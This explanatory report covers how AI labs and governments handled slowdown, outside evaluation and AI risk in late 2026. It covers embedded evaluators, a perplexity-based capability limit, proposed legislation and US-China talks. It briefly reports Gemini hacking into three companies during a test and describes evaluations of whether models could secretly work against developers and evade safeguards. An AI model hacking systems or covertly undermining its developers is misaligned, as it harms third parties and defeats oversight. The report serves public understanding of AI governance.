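On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

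Anthropic was apparently less willing at first. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table compares the two companies' main arrangements, based on CNA's account and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practice tasks and rewarding it for doing them well.

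| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can talk to freely |
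| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that are only for internal use |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four evaluators at OpenAI can read Slack, where employees message each other. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said to "imagine being an 'employee'" without it. She considers staff interviews important because they help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any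 substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful protection because readers will at least know that something is missing.

A more basic problem is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Zvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He was still glad that OpenAI had invited credible groups in, which he thought nobody was forcing it to do.

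OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described the program as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. If so, the accord has had some effect even though nobody can enforce it. But Altman's promise in September was much stronger. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired accused the company of retreating from it, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, called it "just an awkward overpromise".

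The former employees have a grievance against OpenAI, and the publisher of Mother Jones, which ran *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is suing the company. But the published terms support their criticism. OpenAI itself says METR's review covers less than METR had proposed.

The new program gives outsiders more time than they had before. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

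Both companies choose their own evaluators, who depend on the companies' goodwill. METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest because it can publish unwelcome conclusions without the company's permission. But a company can still withhold a lot, as Anthropic did when it heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

### A proposal to limit AI by how well it predicts text

Companies that want to slow down together need to agree on what they are slowing. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it did not see in training, and a lower score means better prediction.

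Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Averaging the natural logarithms of 2 and 8 gives a log-perplexity of about 1.39, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

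OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A more recent model reached about 0.76, and Pachocki wrote that it then "started producing groundbreaking results" on open problems in mathematics. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these figures correspond to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at each level, although the differences between levels look tiny. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

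Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He fears that AI could produce a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research would not keep up. He fears this partly because of what he saw in mathematics, where solutions to problems that he and his colleagues had thought about for years appeared one after another in a single Slack thread, an experience he called "deeply surreal". This is close to the kind of exposure Sutskever had in mind, and Pachocki responded by asking for a shared limit.

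Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure. Companies test their models on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't verify them. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score may bring larger gains in ability. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

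A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025. It might also push companies to put more effort into the stages of training that perplexity doesn't measure. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements for this reason, but he did not set a first limit or a date.

Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity would still be a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power, because companies are learning to get more out of the same number of chips.

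OpenAI's published scores gave its competitors a clearer idea of where it stands. In the mathematical models, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous, but it also helps companies enforce any agreement they have.

### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On November 30, Altman and Brockman turned Pachocki's idea into company policy. They proposed two principles for the industry. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is to require a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

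Their reason for the first principle was that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. The test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what models are doing, because this has become harder as models have grown more capable. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control.

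Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He also called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

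Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step toward a common scale, and both companies now say developers should demonstrate better safety before passing certain thresholds. This lends some support to Sutskever's prediction that the companies' strategies would converge. The companies still disagree about who should decide, since OpenAI proposes standards shared among companies and Amodei wants a law.

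Altman and Brockman also described the problem that makes slowing down alone difficult. They wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The frightened company in the two-company game faces the same uncertainty.

### Better models kept arriving

Between September and early December, the leading companies continued to bring out new models:

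- By October, customers could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon.
- On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.
- In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen two or three points between the two releases, but it rose five. Two models are not enough to establish a new trend, but there was no sign of a slowdown.

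However, new releases lag behind what companies are doing. Developers had done much of the work on the autumn's models before Amodei wrote his essay in September. If Anthropic's delay affects customers, they will see the effect in the models of 2027.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of its pace. In October, it reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in its organization. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google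 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

He may have been using the term loosely to mean AI that helps people build its successors, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. Either way, he credited recent success to the same process that Amodei had given as a reason to slow down.

Google has also been less forthcoming about incidents. On September 18, it reported that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

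Elon Musk, who had written "Dario is right" in September, still talked about AI as a race. International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) that he expected xAI's Grok 5 to pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

### Can a company race and slow down at once?

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. According to The Next Web, the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and some signers usually want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

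Amodei said in Anthropic's defense that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and he presented the training delay as another large concession. He also admitted a tension in the company's strategy, because a leading company can more easily persuade others to copy its safety practices but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Zvi replied that a company can also set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough anyway.

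The companies' sacrifices are better evidence against the charge that they are hypocrites than against the charge that they are racing, because a company can accept a six-week delay and still be trying to build self-improving AI before anyone else.

One of StanislavKrym's readers used made-up numbers to explain why continuing might seem rational to Anthropic. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though they consider a 20% chance of disaster terrible. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can use it. If each thinks it is the most careful, they will all continue despite fearing the danger.

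Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

The table grades what the companies have done since September 12 by how much each act gives up.

| Act | Step of cooperation | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones its share sale | Statement | May have cost money, but slowed no model |
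| OpenAI pauses training and halts GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly restraint | Gave up time and a product, after safety problems |
| Anthropic admits METR | Shared information | METR can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI admits four assessors | Shared information | Access is narrower than Altman promised |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores | Shared information | Helps competitors judge its progress |
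| Pachocki, Altman and Brockman propose shared limits | Statement | No limit, date or penalty |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Costly restraint | Gives up at least six weeks, if its account is accurate |
| Anthropic adopts the 14-day rule | Costly restraint | Costs little for now, and is only a trial |
| Anthropic moves staff to safety work | Costly restraint | Leaves fewer people to work on other things |

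None of these acts is an enforceable agreement to slow down. OpenAI's contracts with its assessors cover access and publication, not the pace of training, and Anthropic can end its delay or its 14-day rule at any time. The two companies also acted separately. OpenAI had ended its pause before Anthropic's delay began, so for most of the autumn at least one of them was training at full speed.

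## Have governments and foreign rivals followed?

American and Chinese officials began talks on AI risk in the autumn of 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development. President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay, and by early December Congress had passed no law limiting how fast the most capable models improve.

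### "Whoever wins with AI wins"

Trump has rejected the AI slowdown that CEOs called for. At his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he later phoned a conference where Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, was speaking. On the call, Trump described the companies' warnings as "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. Huang also considers the risks overblown.

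Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser, had just accused Anthropic and OpenAI of doing this. Trump and Sacks both opposed Amodei's plan, but Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies, while Sacks thought they would protect them.

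Trump did not object to government power over AI companies. In posts quoted in Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose*, he wrote that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them, and that it had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was probably referring to the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. Power that a president uses case by case does little to help companies trust each other. In the two-company game, a fine for racing works because both companies know about it in advance, but neither can predict what Trump will stop.

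On September 29, about two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump presented the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits. Hindustan Times reported that the signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could later become law. It also reported that Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The recent attacks by AI agents may have persuaded him that companies needed more supervision.

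They did not persuade him that AI should advance more slowly. Three days before the accord, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, he told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, that the technology was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it". He also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

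### What Amodei asked Congress to enact

Congress was divided and inactive in mid-September, by The Straits Times' account. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence was still only a bill on November 30, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. It contained an outline for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

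- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when it releases one. It would also report serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
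- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

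Amodei would leave the threshold values to an agency. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want regulation to exempt companies from liability for harm they cause. This partly answers the critics who noticed that his September essay left out liability.

The power to block training or internal use would go far beyond the state laws in force. California's law, for instance, does not let the state block a model over the developer's inadequate safeguards. The federal outline would also cover models that companies use only internally, which the White House's response to Claude Mythos did not.

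Critics disagreed over whether Amodei had asked for too much or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it off. He also expected established companies to write the rules in their own favor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal.

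Pressure for a law had also been growing inside Congress. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, asked how many more such warnings lawmakers needed. According to VOA, she said Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027".

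The Bulgarian news story *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that her party takes control of Congress in January 2027. That makes hearings and votes on such bills more likely. But Trump could veto any law he thought would slow American AI, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill would also need many Republican votes.

### The United States and China start talking

In June 2026, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Three months later, teams from the two countries discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington that week. The White House announced afterward that the two governments had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create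 a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China would each be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected the two governments to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be cooperation by sharing information, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Testing methods are relatively safe to share because a country can explain how it looks for a dangerous ability without explaining how to build one.

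Trump set narrow limits on this sharing. He told reporters in September that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others and that he was "not looking to open it up". In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent also warned against having illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put the earlier understanding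 in writing.

An unwritten promise is easy to break, and both militaries have a reason to break this one because waiting for human approval slows them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that China's military had sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries.

The two governments may have agreed to the AI channel for reasons other than fear of AI. They were also extending a trade truce, cutting tariffs and improving communication between their militaries, and an AI channel fits a general effort to prevent disputes from escalating. Still, Trump agreed to the channel within two weeks of calling the danger a hoax.

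The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a wider forum, was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July. The General Assembly created it in 2025 for governments to discuss cooperation and share lessons, but excluded military AI and gave it no binding powers. The United States had already told the United Nations in September 2025 that it rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, so agreements between Washington and Beijing looked more promising than a global one.

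### What China has said and done

Xi has been more willing than Trump to speak about the danger of AI. During his visit to Washington, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In Shenzhen, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

But Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's approach to this. Amodei wanted to negotiate with China while restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping its companies from copying American models. China's Foreign Ministry called for cooperation instead of confrontation and opposed efforts to hold back the country's technology. The state-backed Global Times said the plan reflected a "Cold War" mentality and argued that restrictions would make AI harder to govern, according to Asianet Newsable's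 *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

The objection serves China's interests, but the plan does contain a real conflict. Restrictions protect the American lead, which lets American companies slow down without an agreement. They also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is about keeping China behind. The New Indian Express applied the model by Roussel and colleagues to this problem. In that model, a state that is behind keeps racing until it thinks losing control would be harmful enough, and taking away its chips doesn't change that judgment. The newspaper noted that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

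Chinese companies have shown no sign of slowing down. Zhipu joined in the Seoul safety promises in 2024, but in September 2026 the technology newsletter ChinaTalk described Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank". Some Chinese companies were also learning from American models. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with an American model and focused on software engineering and long tasks, the skills an AI would need to help build its successor.

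### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei does not expect the two governments to begin with a treaty on the pace of AI. ABC News describes three levels of agreement in his September essay, from a ban on a few dangerous uses to a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express lists a fourth, a full pause. Each successive level requires a country to give up more and let its rival see more.

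| Agreement | What each country gives up | What its rival would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little that it openly wants | Whether released models refuse to help, and whether the state has a secret program |
| Test models before release | Some time and some secrecy | Test methods and results |
| Limit the speed of self-improvement | Some of its research speed | How companies use their models internally |
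| Pause completely | All further gains in ability | Every large computing center |

The narrow ban is the easiest to agree on because neither government gains if a terrorist can build a biological weapon. The danger is also already real. Martin cites a report in which Anthropic described users in unnamed countries trying to get Claude's help with research that could aid such weapons.

Testing before release is harder because the tests would cover hacking, which both governments want to be good at. A test that finds a dangerous flaw in a model may also reveal a useful weapon. Amodei suggested that a global standards body might set the tests, but the United States still keeps its hacking tests classified.

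A speed limit would affect the capability that could decide the race. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. That holds only if both countries slow by similar amounts. If one secretly continues at full speed, the other gives up a large advantage. Outsiders can check what a released model does much more easily than how a company uses it in its own research.

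A full pause, which Amodei opposes, would be the hardest agreement to keep. Each country would give up every benefit of better AI, and the reward for cheating would grow the longer the others complied.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Because an agreement on speed is so difficult, it matters more how much the United States could slow down without one, which depends on the size of its lead. Trump said in September that the lead was at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and that some people said two. Amodei put it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis estimates 6 to 7 months based on public releases, and suggests adding about two more because American companies often hold back their best models for longer.

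Trump's estimate gives the United States much more room to slow down than Amodei's does, although Trump is the one who refuses.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese AI companies depend heavily on American ones, and that people overlook this when they fear China would continue at the same speed and overtake if the United States slowed down. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train their models on the output of American models (distillation), copy techniques that American companies have proven, and can buy training material months later for a fraction of the original price. Without this help, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

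The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half, or 6.5 months.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down alone. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months of their lead and keep about three. If every American company instead matched Anthropic's six-week delay and China did not slow down, the lead would shrink by about a fifth.

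A complete stop would be much more dangerous. China would catch up in about 6 or 7 months if copying the existing American models helped it as much as before, or in about 13 months if it got no further help. The actual time would probably fall in between, since China would have less to copy as it got closer.

ChinaTalk also considers a policy under which American companies keep building but hold each model back for another six months of testing. Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. This option would set the United States back the least, but it would not slow the development of more capable AI. Chinese officials, and everyone else, would also see the newest systems later. If Sutskever is right that people have to see powerful AI before they take it seriously, the policy would delay the change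 of mind that an agreement needs.

The numbers are uncertain. Chinese companies might find ways to do more with fewer chips, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would do so faster than American companies, which have more computing power for experiments. American companies may also be blocking some of the copying. Anthropic's early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, China should fall further behind, which would make a one-sided slowdown safer.

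Recursive self-improvement is a bigger problem for the calculation, which assumes that a month of lead is worth the same whenever it occurs. If AI systems begin to speed up their own development, the first country to reach that point could quickly extend its lead. An American limit on automated research might then weaken the US position far more than the same limit would have in 2024. A shortage of chips would still hold China back, because automated researchers need computing power too.

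Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country could be ahead on some abilities for a few months without gaining military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions whether the United States could still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. American officials tend to assume that the winner takes everything. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Governments will find fewer agreements worth keeping the more they believe this.

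### Nuclear arms control as a precedent

Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep enough to deter an attack. The comparison works for incentives, because both sides can be safer if neither gains much on the other, but it works less well for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites when they signed their first such agreement, SALT I, in 1972. The New Indian Express objects that satellites cannot measure self-improvement, because a data center where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

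SALT I also limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. AI companies could get around a limit on perplexity in a similar way. Embedded evaluators could catch this, but governments would have to let rival or neutral inspectors into their most secretive companies. The superpowers eventually accepted similar inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and monitored what left it.

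A much more ambitious plan had failed at the start. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto for a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Both governments had seen what the weapon could do, but Stalin took that as a reason to get one, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

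The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first major agreements only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. They set up a hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that August. In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), Joseph Nye distinguished between simple learning, where a government finds better means to the same goals, and complex learning, where it changes the goals themselves. The U.S.-China incident channel looks like simple learning so far. Trump has accepted that an accident could be dangerous to both countries, but he still wants the United States to win the AI race.

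The nuclear history suggests that fear can produce agreement, but it is a poor argument for waiting. The United States had about nine bombs when Baruch spoke and more than 25,000 warheads by the time of the crisis, so the later treaties had far more to control and achieved less than he had proposed. The crisis could also have ended in nuclear war. Besides fear, the test ban also drew on earlier work. Diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958, and the United States and Britain had presented a draft of a partial ban two months before the crisis. Once the leaders were ready to agree, the negotiators in Moscow needed less than two weeks. If a similar shock over AI came now, Washington and Beijing would have a channel for reporting incidents, but no public draft of a treaty on self-improvement and no agreed way to measure it.
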